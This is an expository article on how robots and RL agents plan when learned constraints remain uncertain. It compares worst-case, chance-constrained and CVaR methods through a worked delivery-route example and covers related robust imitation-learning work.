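# Planning with uncertain inferred constraints: worst-case, chance-constrained and tail-risk methods

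## What remains unknown after constraints have been inferred

Planning with uncertain inferred constraints means choosing actions when an agent has learned from examples or human feedback what it must not do, but several versions of the rule still fit the evidence. The problem arises in robotics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by collecting reward. Engineers use learned constraints when they cannot write the rule down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where a short gap to the next vehicle is acceptable in slow, dense traffic but dangerous at speed in bad weather, so no single minimum gap suits both. Other rules are so obvious to people that nobody thinks of stating them. Someone who asks a friend to make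 toast does not add a warning not to break the plates, as *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) points out, but a kitchen robot would have to learn this.

Inferring constraints from behaviour is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning or inverse constraint learning. It usually gives the agent a list of candidate constraints, some more probable than others. The agent can then obey every plausible candidate, keep the probability of a violation under a limit, or limit the average severity of violations in the worst cases. Its behaviour can vary greatly depending on which method it uses.

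### Rewards, costs and budgets

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (for a robot, its position and load), actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each state-action pair. "Markov" means the model assumes that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. In an ordinary MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards given less weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

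A constrained MDP adds a second number to every state and action, the constraint cost c, which measures how badly the agent breaks the constraint there. It also sets a budget d, the most cost that the agent may run up. The problem becomes:

maximize E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here E stands for the expected value, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at time t. (Many papers write the budget as ε. In chance constraints the same letter stands for a permitted probability of violation, which is a different quantity.)

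A positive budget gives a soft constraint. With d = 1, a policy with a one-in-twenty chance of a cost of 10, and otherwise no cost, has an expected cost of 0.5 and satisfies the constraint, even though one run in twenty costs ten times the budget. A budget of zero gives a hard constraint. Because costs cannot be negative, the expected cost is zero only if every possible outcome has zero cost.

Replacing the budget with a penalty subtracted from the reward can change how an agent behaves when the task changes, as Liu and colleagues show with a small example. The shortest path to a goal earns 10 and passes through a certain state; the second shortest earns 9 and avoids it. An expert always takes the second. A learner can explain this with a constraint that rules the state out, or with a penalty of, say, 1.5 for entering it, which reduces the shortest path's reward to 8.5. Both explanations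 reproduce the expert's behaviour. If the task then changes so that the second path earns only 8, the agent with the penalty takes the shortest path, since 8.5 is more than 8, while the agent with the constraint still avoids the state.

One more piece of notation makes these problems much easier to handle. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

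ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) shows that, apart from that factor, a policy's expected reward is the sum of r(s, a) weighted by ρ(s, a), and its expected constraint cost is the sum of c(s, a) with the same weights. Both are therefore linear in ρ, so a standard linear program can find the best policy for a finite problem with known costs. When the costs are uncertain, a planner can still compute a policy's visit frequencies ρ once, because they do not depend on which constraint is true, and then use the same weighted sum to calculate the policy's expected cost under any number of candidate constraints.

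### Why demonstrations leave many constraints possible

An observer can infer constraints from the reward an expert gave up during a demonstration. If a courier who wants to arrive early walks around a courtyard when the way across is shorter, something about the courtyard is probably off limits. Avoiding a slower path is no evidence that it is forbidden, since a sensible courier would have avoided it anyway. The detour thus supports two conclusions: every place on the path taken is permitted, and each faster path contains at least one place that is not. The observer cannot tell which place that is, or how far the forbidden area extends behind it.

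Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted how many possible unsafe sets remain after an observer watches an expert move through a grid of 5 by 5 cells. Each cell is either safe or unsafe, so there are initially 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, possible sets. The expert takes the shortest safe path around a U-shaped obstacle, with different starts and goals. If the observer uses only the fact that the visited cells are safe, 262,144 sets remain after one demonstration and 256 after four. If the observer also uses the fact that each shorter path the expert did not take must contain at least one unsafe cell, only 3 sets remain after four demonstrations.

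Inference leaves three possible constraint sets, which differ in two cells. In every task, any path shorter than the expert's that runs through one of these cells also runs through the other, so no number of further demonstrations of the same kind would distinguish between the sets.

The interior of a forbidden region is even harder to establish. For a robot that moves at most a distance Δx per time step, Chou and colleagues prove that the states an observer can learn are certainly unsafe all lie in an outer layer of the region no thicker than Δx. To conclude that a state deep inside is unsafe, the observer would need a trajectory that scores better on the demonstrator's objective than the demonstration and on which every other state is safe. No such trajectory exists, because the robot must land in the outer layer before it can get deep inside. If a forbidden hall is ten metres across and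 the robot moves at most half a metre per step, demonstrations alone can never show that the middle nine metres are forbidden. In continuous time, the layer shrinks to the region's boundary.

An observer can fill in the interior of a forbidden region by assuming a shape, such as a box, but the positions of its edges remain uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) gives an example in which one demonstration and two points known to be safe leave the box's upper limits undetermined in both directions, so infinitely many boxes fit. The paper later considers robots that must plan with such sets of possible boxes, which can be large.

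Demonstrations do not even settle whether the constraint is very small or very large. As Kim and colleagues note, the data cannot distinguish two constraints that differ only on states the expert never visits. A learner can forbid everything the expert did not do, which fits the demonstrations perfectly but leaves the agent unable to do anything new. It can instead forbid only the few states and actions needed to explain the expert's detour, a convention that Liu and colleagues describe as common in the field. This gives usable answers, but it is only a rule for choosing among constraints that fit the data equally well. The smallest constraint that explains the detour may well be smaller than the true one, in which case the agent will treat some forbidden states or actions as allowed.

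Demonstrations of several tasks leave less uncertainty about the constraint than demonstrations of one. A kitchen robot that has watched people serve food and clear the table has seen more permitted behaviour than one that has watched only the serving, so it has less reason to forbid harmless movements. Identifying the constraint exactly takes many more demonstrations. Kim and colleagues show that demonstrations determine the constraint uniquely, up to its scale, if there are as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, each policy is exactly at the constraint's limit, and none is a mixture of the others. For a grid of 25 cells with eight moves per cell, that means 200 expert policies. They call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems and aim instead for a policy at least as safe as the expert's.

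It can also be unclear what a learned constraint represents. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) consider an expert driving through a forest. The true constraint is to avoid hitting the trees, but a good driver also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as high speed a metre from a trunk. The best driving is the same whether the constraint covers only the trees or this larger set of states, so a learner cannot tell from safe demonstrations which one applies. The difference matters when the learner drives another vehicle, because the larger set depends on how the expert's car brakes and steers. A car with better brakes could safely enter some of those states, while a heavier one might need to avoid more.

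All of this assumes that the observer knows the expert's reward. If the reward is also unknown, the expert may have taken a detour because the shorter route was prohibited or because they preferred the longer one. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can produce the same trajectories.

Recent methods learn more from the same data but do not remove the ambiguity. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a model of the robot's movements on safe demonstrations and use it to generate nearby behaviour that would have earned a higher reward. Since the expert avoided this behaviour, the method treats it as evidence of what the constraint forbids, and no robot has to carry it out. The resulting neural network represents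 one estimate of the constraint. Yue and colleagues instead try to recover the whole set of constraints that would make the expert's policy optimal, because the exact constraint is not identifiable.

### A belief over constraint hypotheses

A constraint hypothesis is a constraint that is compatible with the demonstrations or feedback and so could be the true one. The posterior, or posterior belief, gives each hypothesis a probability after the agent has taken the data into account. In the grid example, an observer with no reason to prefer any of the three remaining sets would give each a probability of one third, though knowledge of how buildings are laid out might justify unequal probabilities. These probabilities assume that the true constraint is one of the listed hypotheses. If it is not, a plan that satisfies the leading hypothesis may still violate the true constraint, even if that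 hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.70.

A credible set is a set of hypotheses that together have a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. A planner can use it to ignore the least probable hypotheses, though one of those may be true.

Beliefs about constraints can also come from people's rankings of groups of demonstrations, which Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) use to infer constraints in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*. Their method can represent violations of different severity, so hypotheses may differ in how bad a violation is as well as where it occurs.

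The posterior describes epistemic uncertainty, which is the agent's uncertainty about which hypothesis is true. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes of the agent's actions. For example, a robot may know that a corridor is forbidden but still skid into it on a wet floor. More demonstrations can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but they do not change how slippery the floor is.

Uncertainty about a robot's motion and uncertainty about the constraint itself have different effects over repeated trips. If a robot has a 2% chance of skidding into a violation on each trip, it will commit about two violations in a hundred trips. If instead there is a 2% probability that its usual route is forbidden, a hundred trips on that route will produce either no violations or a hundred. The expected number is two in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

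### The delivery example

A small example shows how the planning methods diverge. A robot making a delivery can take route A, B or C, or choose D and wait for an escort. The constraint hypotheses, H1 to H4, have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The last four columns give the constraint cost of each option if that hypothesis is true.

| Route | Minutes | H1 (0.70) | H2 (0.20) | H3 (0.08) | H4 (0.02) |
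|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| D (wait for an escort) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a budget of zero, every positive entry is a violation. H1 permits all four routes, H2 rules out A, H3 rules out A and B, and H4 rules out everything except the escort. Each route has a fixed cost under each hypothesis, so all the uncertainty in the table is epistemic. If H2 is true, a robot that takes route A every day incurs a cost of 2 every day.

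Alternating between routes does not solve the problem. A robot that takes A on half of its trips and C on the other half averages 17.5 minutes. Costs are linear in the occupancy measure, so its average cost is 1 under H2 and 15 under H4. It breaks a hard constraint under every hypothesis that rules out A or C.

H1 and H2 together hold 90% of the posterior, and H3 brings the total to 98%. The smallest 95% credible set therefore contains H1, H2 and H3 but omits H4, the hypothesis under which route C has the highest cost in the table. A robot that planned using only the most probable hypothesis would take A and arrive in ten minutes. A robot required to avoid violations under every hypothesis would have to wait for the escort and take 60 minutes. Routes B and C fall between these two options. B is quicker than C but more likely to break the constraint, whereas C would break it far more badly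 in the one case where it does.

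## Three ways to bound an uncertain constraint, 1950s to 2000

People faced the delivery robot's problem long before robots learned constraints from demonstrations. A manufacturer decides how much to produce before knowing the demand, an engineer designs a bridge without knowing every load it will carry, and a bank buys assets whose future prices are unknown. Between the 1950s and 2000, researchers in finance and operations research (the mathematics of planning) developed three ways to limit what can go wrong with such decisions, and all three are still standard. *Mathematical Modeling of a Cognitive Continuum Digital Shadow for Large-Scale, Cross-Facility Workflows* (2026) presents them as tools for scheduling work across several facilities.

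In all three approaches, a plan's constraint cost C is a random number because it depends on something the planner does not know. For the robot, C takes one of the four values in a route's row of the table, each with the posterior probability of its hypothesis. The simplest limit caps the average, E[C] ≤ d, as a constrained MDP does. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, considers the average meaningful when someone repeats a decision many times and fluctuations are of little concern, since low costs on some occasions offset high ones on others. This offsetting does not happen for the robot, because a route's cost is the same on every trip.

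### Chance constraints

Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, proposed a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. A chance constraint lets a plan exceed its budget, but only with a limited probability:

P(C > d) ≤ ε

Here P(C > d) is the probability that the cost exceeds the budget d, and ε is the risk level. With a hard constraint (d = 0) and ε = 0.05, the robot may take a route if the hypotheses that forbid it have a combined posterior probability of at most 5%. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe this as a compromise for problems in which satisfying the constraint in every case would be too costly or impossible.

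A planner can sometimes replace a chance constraint with an equivalent one that contains no probabilities. Charnes and Cooper (1963) studied when this works in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*. Suppose the share of a robot's battery used on a trip is normally distributed, with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. To run out on at most 5% of trips, the robot must start with a charge of at least 40 + 1.645 × 5, or about 48.2%, where 1.645 is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution.

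Nemirovski and Shapiro give two reasons why most chance constraints are much harder to handle. The first is that the probability may be difficult to compute. Even for a single linear inequality whose coefficients are spread evenly over a box, no algorithm can compute it to high accuracy in a reasonable time as the number of coefficients grows, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A planner can estimate the probability by simulation instead, but small risk levels need a great many runs. If the probability of a violation is 1 in 10,000, for example, 10,000 runs produce only one violation on average.

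A planner with a short list of constraint hypotheses avoids this trouble, since it only has to add up the probabilities of the hypotheses that a plan violates. It still faces the other difficulty, because the acceptable plans may not form a convex set, meaning that a blend of two acceptable plans may be unacceptable. Suppose a robot has two routes, each forbidden by a different hypothesis with a probability of 4%. Either route meets a 5% limit, but a robot that alternates between them breaks the constraint if either hypothesis is true, which has a probability of 8%. The acceptable plans can therefore lie in separate regions, and an algorithm that improves a plan in small steps may get stuck in a region that does not contain the best plan. To be sure of finding the best plan, the planner may have to try leaving different subsets of the hypotheses unsatisfied, and twenty hypotheses have more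 than a million subsets.

There are exceptions, such as a linear constraint with normally distributed coefficients and a risk level below one half. A general workaround is the scenario approach, in which the planner draws random samples of the unknown data and looks for a plan that satisfies the constraint in every sample. It needs many samples when the permitted risk is small. For a problem with 200 decision variables, a risk level of 1% and 99% confidence in the result, the formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote requires 285,063 samples.

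When a problem has several constraints, the planner must also choose whether to limit the probability that each one fails or the probability that any of them fails. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* uses the second option, which is stricter for the same limit.

*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the model includes the cost of correcting a bad outcome. It concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". One problem is that a chance constraint ignores how bad a violation is. Route C has a 2% probability of violating the constraint, so it passes a 5% limit. Its cost under H4 is 20, but it would still pass if that cost were 20 million.

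### Robust optimization

Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, did without probabilities. In his formulation, the planner knows only that the resources each activity uses lie somewhere in a given set. A plan is acceptable if every possible combination of these amounts stays within the available resources. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, developed the idea into a general method. They replace an uncertain problem with its "robust counterpart", in which the constraint reads:

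C(x, h) ≤ d for every h in U

Here x is the plan, h is one possible value of the unknown data, and U, the uncertainty set, contains all the values the planner wants protection against. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had in mind engineering constraints whose violation could ruin a chemical process or make a structure collapse.

When U is a finite list, the robust counterpart contains one copy of the constraint for each entry. If the original problem was a linear program, the new one is too. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski found this case mathematically uninteresting and rather limited, because a list would need an unrealistic number of entries to describe a typical uncertainty set. But a robot faces this case when it has inferred a short list of constraint hypotheses.

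Ben-Tal and Nemirovski preferred ellipsoidal uncertainty sets, which leave out the most extreme combinations of errors. If each of a hundred coefficients can be wrong by up to 5%, a planner that allows for every combination must prepare for all hundred to be wrong in the worst direction at once. They showed that linear programs with ellipsoidal uncertainty can still be solved efficiently, and they described Soyster's setting as the most conservative version of the approach.

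A well-chosen uncertainty set also limits the probability of violating a constraint. Nemirovski and Shapiro consider errors that are independent, have mean zero and stay within known bounds. If a plan satisfies a linear constraint throughout an ellipsoid of radius Ω, measured in units of those bounds, its probability of violating the constraint is at most exp(−Ω²/2). For a radius of about 2.45, this upper limit is 5%.

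Similarly, a plan that is safe under every hypothesis in a 95% credible set has at most a 5% posterior probability of a violation. In the delivery example, the smallest such set omits only H4, and the fastest route that is safe under the rest is C. But a plan can meet the 5% limit and still be unsafe under a hypothesis in the set. For the two routes above, a 95% credible set can leave out at most one of the 4% hypotheses, so worst-case planning over the set rejects at least one route that the chance constraint allows.

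In some engineering problems, this protection reduces performance very little. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski designed a cantilever arm, a structure of thin bars, to be as stiff as possible under its expected load. Its compliance, a measure of how much it gives way, was 1 under that load but rose above 3,000 under a small force from another direction, one-tenth as strong. The robust design had a compliance of 1.0024 under the expected load and at most 1.003 under any of the small forces. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) later studied 90 standard test problems in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* and again found that robust solutions were almost as good as ordinary ones.

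They explain that practical problems often have many nearly optimal solutions, so a planner can pick a stable one and lose little by it. The delivery robot, however, has only four options, and guarding against the improbable H4 more than doubles the time it needs. A worst-case constraint gives equal weight to every hypothesis in the set, however improbable, and no weight to those outside it. Royset considers this most suitable when there is little information for estimating probabilities. If the set contains enough possibilities, there may be no useful plan left. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a self-driving car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage.

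### Conditional value-at-risk

By the 1990s, value-at-risk (VaR) was a popular measure of possible losses in finance. For a tail share q, it is the smallest number v such that P(C > v) ≤ q. Requiring VaR to be at most d is therefore the same as imposing a chance constraint with budget d and ε = q, and it also ignores how far the cost exceeds the budget. Majumdar and Pavone compare two plans. The first costs 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the second costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. At q = 0.3, VaR is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that minimized VaR would choose the second despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion.

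Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share q of cases.

For the harmless plan, the worst 30% consists of the 20% chance of a cost of 3 and another 10% at a cost of 2, for an average of about 2.67. For the other plan, the average is more than six billion. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a preprint of a paper that appeared in 2000, made this quantity practical to optimize. For costs, their formula is:

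CVaR_q(C) = min over σ of { σ + (1/q) · E[(C − σ)₊] }

C is the uncertain cost, q is the tail share and E is the average over the posterior. The term (C − σ)₊ is the amount by which the cost exceeds σ, or zero if it does not. The threshold σ is a number that the planner may choose freely, and "min over σ" means that it takes the choice that makes the expression in braces smallest. (Papers that write α = 0.95 for the confidence level mean q = 0.05.)

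Royset interprets σ as money set aside in advance. Each unit in reserve costs one unit, and any shortfall costs 1/q times its size. Adding to the reserve lowers the expected total cost as long as the probability of a shortfall is greater than q. The best σ is therefore the value-at-risk, and the second term adds the average excess in the tail.

For route A at q = 0.10, the expression equals 7.6 when σ is 0, 3.6 when σ is 2 and 10 when σ is 10. The minimum, 3.6, is the average cost over the worst 10% of the distribution, which consists of a 2% probability of a cost of 10 and 8% at a cost of 2. A simpler definition, the average of all costs at or above the value-at-risk, would wrongly give 2.53 because it includes the whole 28% probability of a cost of 2. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed that the distribution of costs had no jumps, meaning that no single cost had positive probability.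 They extended CVaR to distributions with jumps in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002). Posteriors over a list of hypotheses always have jumps, so Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the minimization formula when a robot is uncertain about rewards.

The formula also avoids the main computational problem with chance constraints. If the cost under each hypothesis is a convex function of the plan, the expression in braces is convex in the plan and σ together. An algorithm can then adjust both at once, and any local minimum it finds is also the global minimum. With linear costs and a finite list of hypotheses, a limit on CVaR becomes a set of linear constraints:

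σ + (1/q) Σᵢ pᵢuᵢ ≤ d, with uᵢ ≥ Cᵢ − σ and uᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here pᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i, Cᵢ is the plan's cost if that hypothesis is true, and uᵢ is an extra variable for the amount by which Cᵢ exceeds σ. The planner does not have to decide which hypotheses to ignore. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this kind of linear program to minimize the CVaR of investment portfolios, and Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, used it to maximize returns under a limit on CVaR. Later work applies the same kind of limit to policies with uncertain constraint costs.

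A limit on CVaR implies a chance constraint with the same budget and ε = q. If C exceeded d in more than a share q of cases, it would exceed d in every case in the worst share q, and so would its average over those cases. A plan with CVaR of at most d therefore has P(C > d) ≤ q. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that CVaR is the least restrictive condition within a broad family of convex conditions that guarantee a chance constraint. Control engineers still use CVaR to guarantee chance constraints, as in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Control for Interacting Agents under Logical Constraints* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026).

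Meeting a chance constraint does not guarantee meeting a CVaR constraint with the same budget. Route A has only a 2% probability of exceeding a budget of 3, so it meets a 10% chance constraint, but its CVaR is 3.6, which is over the budget.

A CVaR budget of 3 limits the probability of a cost above 3, but does not directly limit the probability of smaller violations. A CVaR budget of zero, like a zero budget for the expected cost, would require every possible cost to be zero, so the planner would again have to satisfy the constraint under every hypothesis. The control papers avoid this by measuring a signed distance from the limit, which is negative when the system is safely inside it. Cases that stay within the limit can then offset a small violation in the tail.

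### Coherent measures of risk

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Majumdar and Pavone explain them by imagining an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs. If one robot costs at least as much as another in every case, its deposit should be no smaller (monotonicity). Adding a fixed fee to every outcome should raise the deposit by that fee (translation invariance), and doubling every cost should double the deposit (positive homogeneity). The deposit for two robots together should not exceed the sum of their separate deposits (subadditivity), since one robot may do well when the other does badly.

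VaR lacks the last property. Lehigh University's *ISE 347/447 Lecture 24* gives the example of two $100 bonds, each with a 4% chance of default. At a tail share of 5%, each bond has a VaR of zero. If the defaults are independent, the chance of losing nothing on the pair is 0.96², or about 92%, so the VaR of the pair is $100. The CVaR is $80 for each bond and about $103 for the pair, well below the sum of $160.

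CVaR has all four properties, but so do the expected cost, which CVaR equals at q = 1, and the worst-case cost, which it approaches as q approaches zero. Coherence therefore does not help in choosing q. Majumdar and Pavone also question whether subadditivity makes sense for low-level control, such as a humanoid robot that must keep its torso upright while looking at a target. The robot cannot do one without the other, so there are no separate risks to add up. Subadditivity is still useful for computation in such cases, because together with positive homogeneity it makes the measure convex.

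Because CVaR is coherent, it can also be interpreted as a worst case over probabilities. Every coherent measure equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR, that set contains every distribution that gives each hypothesis at most 1/q times its posterior probability. At q = 0.10, the probability of H4 can rise from 0.02 to 0.20, and that of H3 from 0.08 to 0.80. With these weights, route A's expected cost is 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 2, which is again 3.6. A limit on CVaR at this q therefore also protects against a posterior that understates the probability of some hypotheses by up to a factor of ten. It does not protect against a constraint missing from the list, because that constraint has a posterior probability of zero, which reweighting cannot raise.

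Majumdar and Pavone report that in 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision changed its guidelines to replace VaR with CVaR for market risk. Wang and Zitikis (2020) call expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, the most important risk measure in banking practice.

### Four choices for the delivery robot

The table gives each route's risk under the different criteria.

| Route | Minutes | Probability of violation | Expected cost | CVaR (q = 0.10) | Worst cost |
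|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 3.6 | 10 |
| B | 14 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 3 |
| C | 25 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 20 |
| D (wait for an escort) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A route's violation probability is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that forbid it. For B, these are H3 and H4, which gives 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The expected cost weights each cost by its probability, so C's is 0.02 × 20 = 0.40. CVaR is the average cost of the worst 10% of cases. For B, these all cost 3. For C, they are the 2% of cases that cost 20 and another 8% that cost nothing, which gives an average of 4.0.

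Suppose the robot always takes the fastest route that its criterion allows. If the limit on expected cost is 1, the robot takes A. If the limit on CVaR is 3, A is too risky, so the robot takes B. A hard constraint with a 5% risk level rules out A and B but allows C. If the robot must satisfy the hard constraint under every hypothesis, it waits for the escort.

The criteria disagree about B and C, and not only because the limits differ in strictness. C is a fifth as likely as B to violate the constraint, yet it is the riskiest route by CVaR. As the permitted probability of violation falls from 30% to zero, the robot switches from A to B, then to C and finally to D. As the permitted CVaR falls, it switches from A to B at 3.6 and from B to D at 3.0. It never chooses C under a CVaR limit, because any limit that allows C also allows A, which is faster. C is also riskier than B by expected cost,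 so the disagreement comes from accounting for severity and not only from looking at the tail.

Which ranking is better depends on what the costs represent. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events, such as hitting an obstacle, but not for outcomes that vary in severity. If the constraint says only that the robot must not enter a ward, and every entry is equally bad, the difference between 3 and 20 doesn't matter and C is better than B. If the costs measure harm, B's more frequent but milder violations may be preferable. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) also considers both VaR and coherent measures appropriate, depending on the task.

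CVaR needs costs on a meaningful scale, which is why Majumdar and Pavone start by requiring costs to be expressed in money. If C's cost under H4 were 14 instead of 20, its CVaR would be 2.8 and C would look safer than B. CVaR also depends on the probabilities. If H4's probability were 1.5% instead of 2%, C's CVaR would fall to 3.0, the same as B's. If it were 6%, C would no longer meet the 5% chance constraint, and the robot would have to wait for the escort.

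## Imitation when the reward is unknown, 2007 to 2021

Machine-learning researchers studied planning with uncertain rewards before they turned to uncertain constraints. In imitation learning, a robot watches an expert and tries to do the same task well. Many reward functions usually explain the same demonstrations, just as many constraints can, so the robot must choose a policy without knowing the true reward. The earliest robust methods planned for the worst reward that the designer's assumptions allowed. By 2020, a user could choose how much weight the robot gave to the worst cases.

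### A game against the reward function

Most of these methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of features. For a car, the features might be its speed, whether it has avoided a collision and whether it is on the road. The robot can measure the features but does not know their weights, w. If μ(π) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy π, the policy's expected return is the weighted sum w · μ(π).

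Abbeel and Ng (2004) had the robot match the expert's feature totals. Its return is then close to the expert's, whatever the weights are. But as Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out, such a robot does almost as well as a good expert and almost as badly as a bad one. They replaced matching with a game:

max over π of min over w of [ w · μ(π) − w · μ_E ]

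Here μ_E lists the expert's feature totals. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1, so the designer has to define every feature so that more of it is better. For each policy the robot could pick, an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it compare worst with the expert's. The robot looks for the policy whose worst comparison is best.

The robot can always do at least as well as the expert in this game. If it can randomize over policies, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the result is the same when the opponent moves first. The robot would then know the weights and could use the best policy for them, which cannot be worse than the expert's. It does strictly better if some policy collects more of every feature than the expert's does.

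To find the policy, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on all features and compute the best policy for those weights. They then reduce the weights, most for the features on which this policy did best relative to the expert, and repeat, so each round concentrates on the features that earlier policies neglected. Finally, the robot picks one of the computed policies at random and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

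They tested the method in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. A robot that matched this expert's features also had 1.1, while the game-theoretic robot drove just as fast with 0.5. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. The feature-matching robot had the same collision rate, but the game-theoretic robot drove at medium speed and had no collisions. It drove the same way when it had no expert to watch and maximized its worst-case return.

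These gains depend on knowing which features are good. When a designer is unsure about a feature, Syed and Schapire recommend including it twice, once with its sign reversed. If the designer does this for every feature, the opponent can punish the robot for going above or below the expert's totals. The robot then does best by matching the totals exactly, so it copies the expert again.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solved the problem with a linear program called LPAL. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the robot compares worst with the expert, so the robot can maximize a single number B, subject to beating the expert by at least B on every feature. These conditions are linear in the occupancy measure because the robot's feature totals are. With a standard solver, LPAL found solutions up to a hundred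 times faster than existing methods, and it produced a single policy instead of a random choice among several.

A worst-case planner gives far-fetched weights as much influence as likely ones. Brown and colleagues object that LPAL guards against rewards that completely contradict the demonstrations. If the robot has a posterior over reward functions, one compromise is to maximize the return that it will reach with, say, 95% probability. This is the value-at-risk criterion, applied to low returns instead of high costs. Brown and colleagues cite Delage and Mannor's *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (2010) for the result that finding the best policy by this criterion is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. As with chance constraints, the planner has to choose which 5% of the posterior to ignore. With 2,000 equally probable reward functions,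 there are more than 10¹⁷⁰ ways to choose the 100 to ignore.

### Worst-case planning in Inverse Reward Design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) still plans for the worst case, but only among reward functions sampled from a posterior. The robot treats a reward function that a designer has written and tested as evidence of what the designer wants. In the paper's example, the designer pictures a robot crossing grass and dirt to reach a target, but forgets that the real environment also contains lava.

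They assume that a designer is likely to write weights w̃ if those weights lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended weights w:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp( β w · μ̃ )

The vector μ̃ lists the feature totals that the robot collects in training when it follows w̃, and β describes how good the designer is at choosing w̃. Since the training environment has no lava, the weight on lava does not affect μ̃. This weight is therefore as uncertain in the posterior as it was in the prior.

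Maximizing the expected reward would waste this information. It gives the same plan as treating the average weights as true, so a terrain that is equally likely to be worth −10 or +10 would count as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights w₁, …, w_N from the posterior and maximize the worst case over the set. They tried two versions:

- One worst case for the whole trajectory ξ: maximize minᵢ wᵢ · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) is the trajectory's feature total.
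- A separate worst case at every step: maximize Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ · φ(sₜ).

Suppose one sampled reward function assigns −5 to swamp and 0 to gravel, and another does the reverse. A path that crosses one cell of each is worth −5 if the planner takes the worst case over the whole trajectory and −10 if it takes the worst case at each step, although no sampled reward function gives the path −10. The stepwise planner is more cautious, and it was also much more reliable in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suggest this is because they had a limited number of samples. With one worst case per trajectory, a single sample has to contain bad values for every dangerous terrain, whereas the stepwise planner can take each bad value from a different sample.

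Sample size also affects how cautious the robot is. A reward function with a posterior probability of 2% has about a 33% chance of appearing among 20 samples and a 98% chance of appearing among 200. A robot that draws more samples therefore usually behaves more cautiously, even with the same evidence and the same stated attitude to risk.

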